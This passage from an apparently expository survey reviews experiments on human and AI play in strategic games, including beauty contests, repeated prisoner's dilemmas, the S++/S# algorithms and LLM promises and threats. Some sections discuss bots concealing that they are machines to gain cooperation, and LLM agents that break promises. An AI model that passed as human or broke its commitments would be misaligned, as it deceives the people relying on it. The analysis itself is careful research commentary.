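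Larger models tend to guess lower. Within the Llama family, the average guess in the same game fell from 53 for a model with 1 billion parameters to 18 for one with 405 billion. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, also concludes that depth of reasoning rises with size, but tested only the older Qwen 2.5 family.

A model's guess also depends on what it assumes about its opponents. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to play the contest against people and against other AI models, 50 times each. The table gives the median guesses for five of these models.

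| Model | Against people | Against other AI models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 |

Twenty-three of the 28 models guessed significantly lower against AIs than against people, and twelve of those had a median guess of zero against AIs. Kim calls 21 of the 23 self-aware, excluding two whose median guess rose again when the prompt described the other AIs as similar to them. But guessing lower against AIs requires only an association between AI and rational play, which a model could have picked up from its training text.

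The students' belief would have been a much better guide against opponents like these. If two models both guess 20 in the original three-player contest, a person who guesses 23 loses and one who guesses zero wins. If both models guess zero, the person has to guess zero to get a share of the prize. GPT-3.5 itself still answered 50 in October 2025. But Barak and Costa-Gomes's instructions named only "Chat-GPT" and "Claude", and those names now refer to models that play quite differently. People may base their expectations on the name, even though a model's behaviour depends on its version.

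The beauty contest may overstate how well newer models reason, because their training data probably includes decades of writing about it. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, therefore built games with unfamiliar payoffs in which each of the first ten or so levels of reasoning implies a different choice. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models responded accurately even to opponents who reasoned many levels deep, whereas earlier experiments had looked for at most about four levels in people. When the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past choices, their accuracy fell sharply. They usually calculated the best response correctly but to an opponent of the wrong level, the same kind of mistake the students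 had made about GPT-3.5.

### Have people's expectations followed?

None of these experiments measured what people expect of LLMs both before and after the models improved. The nearest evidence comes from *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), which reports three tournaments held in late 2025. More than 200 people each divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and in each match the player with more trips to a state won it. They could submit a different strategy for each tournament. One tournament was among people only, one included a few LLM strategies, and one had as many LLM strategies as human ones.

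People hardly changed their strategies when the LLMs joined. Dagaev and colleagues infer that people treated LLMs much like human competitors, which would mean that the distinction some students drew in 2024 had faded or never applied to this game. But participants may instead have thought it wasn't worth devising three strategies when the prizes were signed popular-science books and a lunch. They also had little to gain, because several of the best human strategies did well in all three tournaments.

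The participants were right not to be intimidated, since people took all of the top ten places in every tournament, even the third, which included strategies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most successful approach was to concentrate on five states without abandoning the other four. Dagaev and colleagues classify this as level 4, counting one level for each state that a player gives up to strengthen the rest. Higher levels brought no reliable advantage once the LLMs had joined. A model that reasons deeply in the beauty contest may therefore be a mediocre opponent in other games, and a person who generalises from one game to another can easily overestimate it.

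### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Overestimating a machine has different consequences when it is an adviser rather than an opponent. A student who thought GPT-3.5 was good at the beauty contest lost nothing by playing against it. If she had asked it how to play against two people who each guessed 29, it would probably have suggested 50. The target would have been 24, and she would have lost.

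Over-reliance means following an algorithm when one's own judgement would do better. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means ignoring an algorithm that would do better. Both can be reasonable responses to a wrong belief. Suppose a person answers 60 per cent of questions correctly on her own. If an algorithm is right 75 per cent of the time but she thinks it is right only half the time, she ignores it and loses 15 percentage points of accuracy. If it is right half the time but she thinks it is right 75 per cent of the time, she follows it and loses 10. Aversion can also come from a preference, such as wanting to make her own mistakes, which correcting her beliefs would not change.

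Designing for a public that generally trusts machines too much, or too little, would be a mistake. Zhou and colleagues found a pooled difference in trust between human and artificial partners that was close to zero, but this average could conceal over-reliance in some tasks and aversion in others. Barak and Costa-Gomes found a similar split within a single game, where many students guessed lower against LLMs and many others guessed higher.

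Beliefs about how cooperative a machine is are particularly unreliable. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found that they differed only modestly in strategic depth, but that their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over a few generations. The four students who counted on LLMs to cooperate could therefore be right about one model and badly wrong about the same company's next one.

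People do much better when they know what their opponents have chosen. In another part of Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, the computer showed the students their opponents' numbers before they chose their own. Of the 72 students, 69 found a winning number against two opponents and 59 did so against eight. By comparison, only 16 chose zero in any of the two-player contests, where it was the safest choice whatever they believed. A designer can therefore expect more from telling people how a system will act in a given situation than from relying on its reputation or on their ability to work out the best response. The designer has to check the description again whenever a new model replaces the old one.

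## Repeated play and reciprocity

Barak and Costa-Gomes's students chose well once they knew what their opponents had chosen. In a repeated game, players see each other's earlier choices, so they can learn how a partner behaves and reward or punish her. Even a player who cares only about her own payoff may cooperate if she expects enough further rounds and thinks her partner will respond to what she does.

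### How much future is enough

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, it pays to cooperate with a partner who uses grim trigger if the chance of another round is at least 35 per cent. To derive this threshold, let δ be that chance, so that the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. A player who always cooperates can expect 30/(1 − δ) points, while one who defects straight away gets 37 points now and 17 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

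30/(1 − δ) ≥ 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 30 ≥ 37 − 20δ, so δ must be at least 7/20, or 0.35. Delaying the defection doesn't help, because a player faces the same calculation in every later round. The threat is also credible, because once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect for good, and defecting is the best response to that. Two players who both use grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.35.

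This threshold assumes that she is certain her partner will reciprocate, so it leaves out the risk of getting 0 for cooperating with a defector. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, use a stricter threshold based on risk dominance, which assumes she thinks her partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect in every round. Her average payoff over the two cases, multiplied by 2(1 − δ), is 30 + 17δ from grim trigger and 54 − 20δ from constant defection. Grim trigger is therefore at least as good if δ is at least 24/37, or about 0.65. The 24 is the sum of greed (7) and fear (17), whereas the lower threshold depends on greed but not on fear.

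In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, where δ was 0.8, grim trigger beats constant defection by 45 points if the partner reciprocates and loses to it by 17 if the partner always defects. Grim trigger is therefore worth trying if a player thinks the chance of reciprocation is at least 17/62, or 27 per cent. If δ were 0.5, she would need to be 74 per cent sure. The payoffs and thresholds are the same for a machine partner, but a player who doubts that a machine will reciprocate needs to expect a longer game before she will risk cooperating with it.

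### Responding to a defection

Grim trigger is simple to analyse but unforgiving. Two other strategies also start by cooperating:

- Tit-for-tat copies whatever the partner did in the previous round.
- Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last choice if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected. This amounts to cooperating only when both players made the same choice in the previous round.

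They differ most after a mistake. Suppose both players use the same strategy and have been cooperating (C) until the first player defects (D) by accident. The table shows the first player's choice followed by the second's.

| Strategy of both players | Mistake | Next round | Second round after | Third round after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
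| Win-stay-lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

Win-stay-lose-shift recovers after one round of mutual defection, but this milder punishment requires more patience. A deliberate defector gains 7 points and then loses only 13 in the next round, so the punishment deters her only if δ is at least 7/13, or about 0.54. The strategy also does badly against a partner who always defects, because it cooperates every other round and averages 8.5 points per round instead of 17.

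### S++ and S#

A strategy that suits the prisoner's dilemma may fail in another game or with another partner. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms in a wide range of two-player repeated games. Only S++ ranked first or second on all six measures at all three game lengths.

S++ combines a set of ready-made strategies, called experts, with a rule for choosing among them. It first calculates several compromises from the payoffs, such as cooperating in every round or taking turns to get the larger payoff. The version that played against people had 13 experts. Five follow one of the compromises, and five more also punish a partner who departs from it until she has lost more than she gained by doing so. With the payoffs above, one round of punishment is enough, because a defector gets 37 + 17 = 54 points over two rounds instead of 60. The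 last three experts include a simple learning algorithm and a cautious strategy that secures the best payoff S++ can guarantee itself.

The choosing rule relies on an aspiration level, which is the average payoff that S++ treats as achievable. S++ sets aside every expert that couldn't reach this level even if things went well, picks one of the others and follows it for several rounds. It keeps an expert that meets the aspiration level and tries others if the payoffs fall short. Then it updates the level:

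new level = *w* × old level + (1 − *w*) × recent average payoff

Here *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. With *w* at 0.9 and a starting level of 30, a run of 17-point rounds against a partner who keeps defecting lowers the level to 28.7. S++ therefore aims for a good outcome at first and lowers its target only gradually.

S++ cooperated well with copies of itself but not with people. In a first study with four repeated games, S++ and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either.

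Crandall and colleagues then added messages and called the result S#. Before each round, both players could send messages from a fixed list. S# generates its messages from the expert it is following, so they describe what it is about to do. It can propose a plan, threaten to punish a departure from it, and announce forgiveness after the punishment. If its partner proposes a plan that could meet S#'s aspiration level, S# considers only the experts that fit the plan, but it gives her proposals less weight if she keeps breaking them.

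In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a turn-taking game with each other and with S#. Messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. These messages are cheap talk, meaning they don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding, but they can help players settle on one of a repeated game's many equilibria.

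Pairs of S# did better than pairs of people, which the researchers attribute to two human habits. Many participants defected after cooperation was established, which almost always lowered their own earnings, and a sizeable share broke their promises. The researchers estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# without these habits, although this assumes that nothing else in their play would have changed.

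The computer interface hid which players were machines, and many participants couldn't tell. The study therefore shows that people respond well to S#'s choices and messages, but not that they would if they knew a machine produced them. S# also depends heavily on its messages. According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a follow-up study, it often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot communicate verbally.

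### The cost of disclosure

A year later, some of the same researchers tested what happens when people know they are playing with a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or S++. They told about half of the participants the truth about whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told the rest the opposite.

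Participants cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the algorithm S++ and 41 per cent with people, mainly because cooperation between people declined over time while S++ kept it steady. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the algorithm's advantage.

The label made no significant difference in the first round. In the second, when participants could respond to what their partner had done, believing that the partner was human multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 1.6, while having a partner who had cooperated in the first round multiplied them by about 2.7. Participants also reciprocated with supposed bots, but cooperated with them less than with supposed humans, whatever the partner had done.

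S++ adapts to its partner, so not all of the ten points come directly from prejudice. Its aspiration level fell further when participants knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A small initial reluctance among participants can therefore grow over 50 rounds. The researchers also told 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

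These results create an ethical conflict, because a bot that hides that it is a bot gets more cooperation, and in this game participants who cooperated more tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who interact with such bots should decide whether to accept the deception. But a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, but admit that blind auditions make hiring fairer as well as more efficient, while hidden bots may conflict with respect and dignity. In comments to Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt favoured a right to know that one is dealing with a bot in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

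The case for concealment is weaker than the ten points suggest. If people knew that bots were allowed to pass as human, they would have reason to suspect any anonymous partner. Participants in the experiment also cooperated less with real people whom they believed to be bots, so a policy of concealment might reduce cooperation with humans as well as machines.

### Separating the label from the behaviour

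People may cooperate less with a machine either because it is a machine or because it plays differently. To separate these explanations, Blonski and colleagues recruited 1,847 people online in late 2023 and early 2024 and assigned each to one of three kinds of partner. Some played with another person. Others played with an "imitator", an algorithm that copied the choices that a randomly selected person from the first group had made in similar situations. The rest played with an "optimiser", which the researchers trained to earn as much as possible against the imitator. Participants knew which kind of partner they had.

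The payoffs were 120, 90, 40 and 0, so the two thresholds for δ were 0.375 and 0.583. Each participant played ten repeated games with the same δ. The table shows how often participants cooperated in the first round of each game, excluding their first three games.

| Chance of another round (δ) | With a person | With the imitator | With the optimiser | Optimiser's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
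| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% | Always defects |
| 0.55 | 53% | 31% | 8% | Always defects |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% | Always cooperates |

The imitator opened games much as people did, so the gap of 11 to 23 points between the first two columns is a fairly good measure of the label's effect. But as in many of the one-shot experiments, nobody received the algorithm's earnings, and the instructions didn't mention them. Part of the gap may therefore arise because participants reasonably didn't care about money that no person would get.

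The comparison between the imitator and the optimiser is harder to interpret, because the two differed in both description and behaviour. In the first game, more than half of the participants initially cooperated with every kind of partner. When δ was low, cooperation with the optimiser dropped sharply in the second game, after participants had seen it defect. This timing suggests that experience mattered more than the description.

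At the highest δ, the label outweighed good behaviour. Participants cooperated less with the optimiser than with people, even though it opened every game by cooperating and people did so only 77 per cent of the time. They also took advantage of it, earning an average of 87 points per round to its 56, although each would have earned 90 if both had always cooperated.

### Emotional displays

A machine can also signal its intentions without words. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) had 945 people in Japan and the United States play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner shown as an animated face. They told participants that the partner was either a person or a machine, but it was always a script that defected first and then played tit-for-tat. Some faces showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the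 participant. Others showed the reverse, and a third group stayed neutral.

When the face belonged to the other country's majority ethnic group, participants cooperated 41 per cent of the time with a supposed person and 34 per cent with a supposed machine. This gap was no longer statistically significant when the face showed cooperative emotions. There was also no significant gap when the face matched the participant's own country.

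These displays affected cooperation even though every partner used the same rule to choose. With faces from the other country, participants cooperated 45 per cent of the time after cooperative displays, 39 per cent after neutral ones and 29 per cent after competitive ones. Only the difference between the cooperative and competitive displays was clearly significant, so there is better evidence that a machine should avoid seeming pleased to exploit people than that a friendly face helps. The experiment found no significant difference between the two countries, unlike Karpus and colleagues' one-shot games.

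### How learning algorithms play each other

S++ starts with a set of sensible strategies. A Q-learning algorithm, by contrast, starts with almost none and learns by trial and error. In the simplest version, it keeps a table with one row for each possible outcome of the previous round and one column for each choice. Each entry estimates the long-run value of making that choice in that situation. After every round, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

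new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (payoff + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here *a* sets how fast the algorithm learns. The algorithm usually makes the choice with the higher estimate, but it sometimes chooses at random to test whether the other choice is better. These random choices become rarer as training goes on.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of such algorithms on 12 versions of the prisoner's dilemma and compared them with pairs of people in laboratory experiments. With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 versions, and the difference was significant in eight.

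In one version, mutual cooperation paid 40 points and δ was 0.75. People cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms less than 1 per cent. Short-sighted incentives don't explain the algorithms' failure to cooperate, because δ was above both thresholds (0.40 and about 0.61 with these payoffs). Algorithms that experimented far more during training did slightly better than people, but only where δ was 0.95 and mutual cooperation paid well.

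The algorithms also used different strategies from people, who mostly play tit-for-tat, grim trigger or constant defection. The algorithms used tit-for-tat too, but they often adopted win-stay-lose-shift, which is rare among people, or a strategy that cooperates only if both players have just defected. Two players who both use this last strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When Kasberger and colleagues shuffled the algorithms among many partners during training, that strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common.

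Blonski and colleagues' optimiser was also a simple reinforcement learner, yet it cooperated when δ was high. One likely reason is that it trained against an imitation of human players, who often cooperate, while Kasberger and colleagues' algorithms trained against other algorithms that also started untrained. A finding that learning algorithms cooperate or defect therefore means little unless it specifies the partners they learned from.

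### Language models in repeated games

LLMs are trained on a great deal of human writing about cooperation, but they don't all play these games alike. Affonso had 25 models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which they knew which round was the last. Backward induction implies defecting in every round, although 10 to 20 per cent of people typically still cooperate in the final one.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and 57 per cent of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87 per cent and stayed above 54 per cent through the ninth round, then never cooperated in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. A person could do well with Gemini 3 Pro for nine rounds and then be surprised when it defects in the tenth, so a trial that stops early could mislead researchers about how the model treats its partners.

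Models also differ in how they respond to a betrayal. In one of Affonso's examples, the partner had cooperated for four rounds and then defected twice. Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating, citing the long-run benefit to both players, while GPT-5 Nano defected.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports a tournament in which LLMs did about as well as the best of 240 classical strategies. The study also compared how quickly people and LLMs adapt when a partner changes strategy, but it had only ten human participants, and its text and results table contradict each other on which group adapted faster.

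### Can language models stand in for human subjects?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to use LLMs as simulated participants. These would be useful only if they responded to changes in the game as people do. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested this by having five small open models play 100 rounds, either with the same partner throughout or with a partner who supposedly changed every round. They compared the models with people from an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. The table shows cooperation rates for people and three of the models.

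| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated about half as often when they would not play the same partner again. Qwen and Gemma cooperated almost as often in both conditions, and Phi cooperated more when there was no future play. Phi's average over the two conditions was 39 per cent, close to the human average of 42 per cent, so a researcher who checked only the overall rate might have considered Phi a good substitute for people.

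Gao and Raffo conclude that current open models are not yet reliable substitutes for human participants. Their evidence is limited because the models were small and dated, and each seems to have played only once in each condition. Larger models may respond better to a change of partner. But Affonso's results also show that a researcher could get almost any cooperation rate by choosing a different model. LLMs may be useful for trying out instructions before an experiment, but a claim about how people behave still needs data from people.

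An accurate simulation of how people treat each other can be a poor guide to how they treat machines. Blonski and colleagues' optimiser learned from a close simulation of human play, but when δ was 0.85 it earned 56 points per round with real participants, compared with 63 for the imitator. The simulation was based on people who thought they were playing with a person, while the real participants knew they were playing with an algorithm.

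## Promises, threats and commitments

People cooperated about twice as often with the algorithm S# when it could send messages, but many of them couldn't tell that the messages came from a machine. People who know their partner is a machine must also decide whether to believe its messages.

### One game, four outcomes

Suppose that Ann decides whether to help Ben, and Ben then decides how to respond.

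| Ann's choice | Ben's response | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Shares | 6 | 6 |
| Helps | Keeps the gains | 2 | 9 |
| Refuses | Lets it go | 4 | 3 |
| Refuses | Retaliates | 1 | 1 |

If both care only about points, Ben will keep the gains if Ann helps and let it go if she refuses. Ann foresees this and refuses, so she gets 4 points and Ben gets 3. What Ben says beforehand can change this outcome only if Ann has a reason to believe it:

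- **Cheap talk.** Ben says that he will share or retaliate, but nothing holds him to it. Ann ignores him and refuses, so the outcome is still 4 and 3.
- **A binding promise.** Ben commits himself to sharing. Ann now gets 6 points by helping and 4 by refusing, so she helps and both get 6.
- **A binding threat.** Ben commits himself to retaliating if Ann refuses, but promises nothing if she helps. Ann gets 2 points by helping and 1 by refusing, so she helps. Ben gets 9.

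A promise or a threat can be either cheap talk or a credible commitment, depending on what backs it. Ben gains from being able to bind himself to a promise or a threat, an idea that *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. Ann gains from the promise but loses from the threat. Ben has a reason to prefer the threat, because he gives up 3 points when he keeps a successful promise and nothing when a threat succeeds. Giving people or machines better ways to commit themselves therefore doesn't always help both sides.

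A statement can be credible without enforcement. If breaking his word would bother Ben more than losing 3 points, Ann can believe his promise. If a refusal would make him angry enough to give up 2 points, as many responders in the ultimatum game are, she should believe his threat. In a repeated game, Ben may also keep his word because he wants Ann's help again. When Ben is a machine, Ann may doubt that it feels guilt or anger, so she has to rely on its record, its rules or the prospect of further rounds.

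### What one conversation changed

Anwar and Georgalos studied people who knew that they were talking to an AI. Between March and June 2026, 234 participants at two British universities each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the payoffs and the 80 per cent chance of another round described earlier. Of these, 180 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had no memory of earlier games. Some couldn't chat with it, some could chat for three minutes before the first round, and others for two minutes before every round. The remaining 54 participants played with each other and could chat briefly before every round.

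The first row of the table shows how often participants cooperated. The others show the estimated share of participants who used each strategy.

| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat per game | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
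| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other conditional strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

A single conversation raised cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent, and further conversations added almost nothing. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least about nine in ten games whether or not it could chat, so the conversation mainly changed what people did. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because the model rarely defected first, so there was little lost cooperation for later conversations to restore.

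They interpret the frequent defection without chat as people exploiting a benevolent machine, as in Karpus and colleagues' one-shot games. But exploitation was expensive here. Without chat, GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, as against grim trigger, a player who always defects can expect 45 points less than one who always cooperates, a difference worth £3.60 in the game that counted for payment. Participants who always defected probably doubted that the model would reciprocate, or didn't realise how much its cooperation was worth.

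When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. So there was no sign of a machine penalty when people could talk, but the experiment can't show that talking removed one, because no participants played with another person without chat.

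The researchers also ran the sessions at two universities. Participants who could chat with the AI were at Lancaster, while those who played the AI without chat or played another person were at Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos argue that the two groups of students were similar. A difference between universities is unlikely to explain a jump of 35 points, but it could more easily explain a gap of 8.

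The strategy estimates suggest that people tended to reciprocate with other people but to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The evidence for less tit-for-tat with the AI is strong, but the increase in unconditional cooperation falls just short of the usual significance threshold. Strategies that depend on the partner's choices still account for 54 per cent of participants who chatted with the AI every round. The strategies are also hard to tell apart when nobody defects, because people who would retaliate at once and people who never would both keep cooperating. Only 16 per cent of rounds in this treatment came after a defection in the same game.

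### Who kept their word?

According to the paper's abstract, participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. The detailed results do not support this as a finding about people, because they combine the participants' statements with the model's. The figure for threats comes from 108 cases in which the partner had just defected, and the speaker defected in response in half of them. It mostly describes GPT-5.2, which made all but about 14 of the 558 threats when people could chat before every round.

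The researchers' measure may also exaggerate how often the model was bluffing. Suppose the model forgave a defection but threatened to punish the next one. If it then cooperated, the measure would apparently count this as a threat the model failed to carry out, even though the other player had not defected again.

Speakers who promised to cooperate if their partner did kept their word 94 to 98 per cent of the time, but again the model made at least nine in ten of these promises. In the every-round treatment, people who stated a rule for playing the game followed it in their next choice in 22 of 26 cases. This is encouraging, but 26 cases are far too few to measure how reliably people keep promises to an AI.

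There is more evidence about promises between people. Participants playing with each other cooperated 85 per cent of the time after a message containing a commitment and 78 per cent after other messages. The gap is small because most participants cooperated anyway, and it doesn't show that making the promise caused them to cooperate.

In the every-round treatments, 12 per cent of people's messages to the AI concerned credibility or reliability, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to other people. This may be because they trusted the AI less, but they also had more time to chat with it, and its messages were long and sometimes raised the subject. Anwar and Georgalos did not measure what participants expected the AI to do. They cite an experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues (2023) in which AI-generated promises were more frequent than human ones, but people believed each one less, so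 overall trust was about the same.

### Agents that sometimes break promises

GPT-5.2 usually cooperated and did what it said. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), Wang, Song and colleagues found that an even more dependable partner did worse. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Players sent each other two messages before choosing. Half of the students knew whether their partners were people or machines, and the main results come from this group.

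The machines were GPT-4 agents prompted with one of three personas. The "cooperative" agents were instructed to care about both players' payoffs, the "selfish" agents only about their own, and the "fair" agents about fairness and their partner's payoff while putting themselves first. None of the prompts included an instruction to cooperate, defect or break a promise.

| Agent's persona | Did it keep its promises? | How much people cooperated, compared with human partners |
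|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Consistently | Less, by about half a standard deviation |
| Fair | Usually | About as much |
| Selfish | Often not | Less, by almost one standard deviation |

People more often agreed to cooperate with fair agents than with human partners, but they also broke those agreements more often. These differences roughly cancelled out, so overall cooperation was about equal.

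Self-interest can't easily explain why people cooperated more with fair agents than with cooperative ones. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the payoffs as 80, 70, 40 and 10. With these payoffs, a player can expect to earn 10 points more by defecting than by cooperating if the agent always cooperates, and 14 more if it cooperates 80 per cent of the time, so she has a stronger selfish reason to defect on the less dependable agent.

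Wang and colleagues think that people respond to a partner who is willing to cooperate but not to be exploited. Participants also expected others to cooperate more with fair agents than with cooperative ones, and these expectations were the strongest predictor of their own cooperation. But the researchers asked about these expectations after the game, so participants may have based their answers on their own play.

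The paper also fits a curve relating people's cooperation to how often an agent broke its promises. The curve rises at first and then falls, and the published coefficients put its peak at a breach rate of about 18 per cent. This does not show that a developer could increase cooperation by making an honest agent break 18 per cent of its promises.

The researchers varied the agents' personas, not their breach rates. The curve combines all three personas, so its left end consists largely of cooperative agents, its middle of fair agents and its right end of selfish ones. These agents also differed in what they said and how often they cooperated, and any of these differences could have affected people's behaviour. People's behaviour may also have affected the breach rates, because agents considered past rounds and their partner's messages when deciding whether to keep an agreement. Wang and colleagues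 describe their findings as correlational. To test whether broken promises help, researchers would have to assign breaches at random while keeping the agent's messages and persona the same.

### Fixed and changing partners

GPT-5.2 usually kept its word in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment and received a lot of cooperation, while agents that always kept their word did poorly in Wang and colleagues' experiment. One likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 cooperated only as long as its partner did. In the treatment with one chat per game, 98 per cent of its contributions to the conversation included a promise and 96 per cent included a threat to punish defection. It could keep its promises and carry out its threats because it would meet the same person in the next round.

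GPT-4 agents couldn't punish anybody in this way, because each person who cheated them moved on to a new partner. A participant who broke a promise to a cooperative agent gained 10 points and lost nothing later. An agent could avoid being exploited only by defecting before it knew what its current partner would do, which often meant breaking a promise. The apparent advantage of dishonesty may therefore come from not cooperating unconditionally. An agent that stays with the same partner can make its cooperation conditional by carrying out its threats.

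If this explanation is right, people in a repeated game are also likely to exploit an AI that cooperates whatever they do. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs, someone who always defects against such an AI can expect 185 points, compared with 150 for someone who always cooperates. Anwar and Georgalos did not test such an AI.

Besides whether partners stayed together, the studies differed in their models, their payoffs and the countries their participants came from. Communication can also help without repeated play. A 2025 study by Niszczota and colleagues, which Anwar and Georgalos cite, found that it increased cooperation with LLMs in one-shot games. A better test would vary only whether partners stay together.

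Wang and colleagues told participants that they would meet a new partner in every round, but someone who plays ten "intelligent machines" in a row may think of them as a single system. If she believes they share a memory, she may expect one machine to punish her for cheating another. The researchers' argument that self-interest can't explain cooperation in their experiment depends on participants not thinking this way.

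### When talk isn't enough

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner breaks a promise loses some points in one round. In a conflict, a broken promise can also shift the balance of power, so that the victim can no longer respond effectively. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) tested this problem with human players in the war game that Clifton cites.

Two countries, A and B, bargain over a prize worth 10 points. In stage 1 they are equally strong, so a war gives each 5 points, minus the 2 that each loses by fighting. In stage 2, A is stronger, so a war gives A 7 points and B 3, again minus 2 each. A demands a share of the prize in stage 1, and B either accepts or goes to war. If B accepts, A states its demand again in stage 2, and B again either accepts or goes to war.

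The supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* works out what rational players would do with and without enforcement:

- **With enforcement**, the computer doesn't let A change its demand. B would get 3 points from a war in stage 1, so A can demand 7 and leave B with 3. B accepts, and there is no war.
- **Without enforcement**, A can raise its demand in stage 2. B would then get only 1 point from a war, so A demands 9. B expects this and goes to war in stage 1, while it can still get 3. Both countries end up with 3.

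A loses 4 points because it is free to break its word. Quek found much more conflict between people when A's promises were not enforceable, which matches at least the direction of the prediction. Hiding each side's cost of war from the other made no significant difference.

Trust can fall anywhere between the two extremes that the theory considers. Suppose B thinks that A will keep its word with probability *p* and will otherwise demand 9 points. If A offers B *s* points in stage 1, B can expect *ps* + (1 − *p*) points from accepting. This is at least as good as a war when *p* is at least 2/(*s* − 1). B must therefore be certain that A will keep its word to accept an offer of 3 points, but *p* need only be 67 per cent for an offer of 4 and 50 per cent for an offer of 5. A more generous promise requires less trust, but A also gains more by breaking it.

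Generosity also mattered in a related experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) on wars caused by a shift in power. High costs of fighting almost eliminated these wars, but only when the rising side made a large enough offer in the first stage. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2013 experiment by Camera, Casari and Bigoni in which even binding promises did not increase cooperation among strangers.

In Quek's game, the computer stopped A from changing its demand, and B knew this. The game suggests that a developer could make an AI system's commitment credible by building in a similar restriction, but the other side would have to know that the restriction existed and that nobody could remove it later. The system's own assurances would not be enough if its owner could change its instructions after the balance of power had shifted.

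### Higher stakes

All of these experiments involved small sums. The 4 points that A lost without enforcement were worth $2, and a participant who cheated one of Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents gained 0.6 yuan, or less than ten US cents.

In theory, the size of the payoffs need not matter. Multiplying every payoff in Ann and Ben's game by 100 would not change the best responses of players who care only about points. It would not change the β thresholds in the Fehr-Schmidt model either, because the gap between the players' payoffs would grow in the same proportion.

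Guilt about breaking a promise may not grow in the same way. Ben keeps his promise in the original game if breaking it would feel worse than losing 3 points. In the larger version, breaking it would have to feel worse than losing 300. If his guilt stayed the same, Ann could rely on his promise in the laboratory but not when much more was at stake. An angry threat would lose credibility for the same reason, while an enforceable commitment would not.

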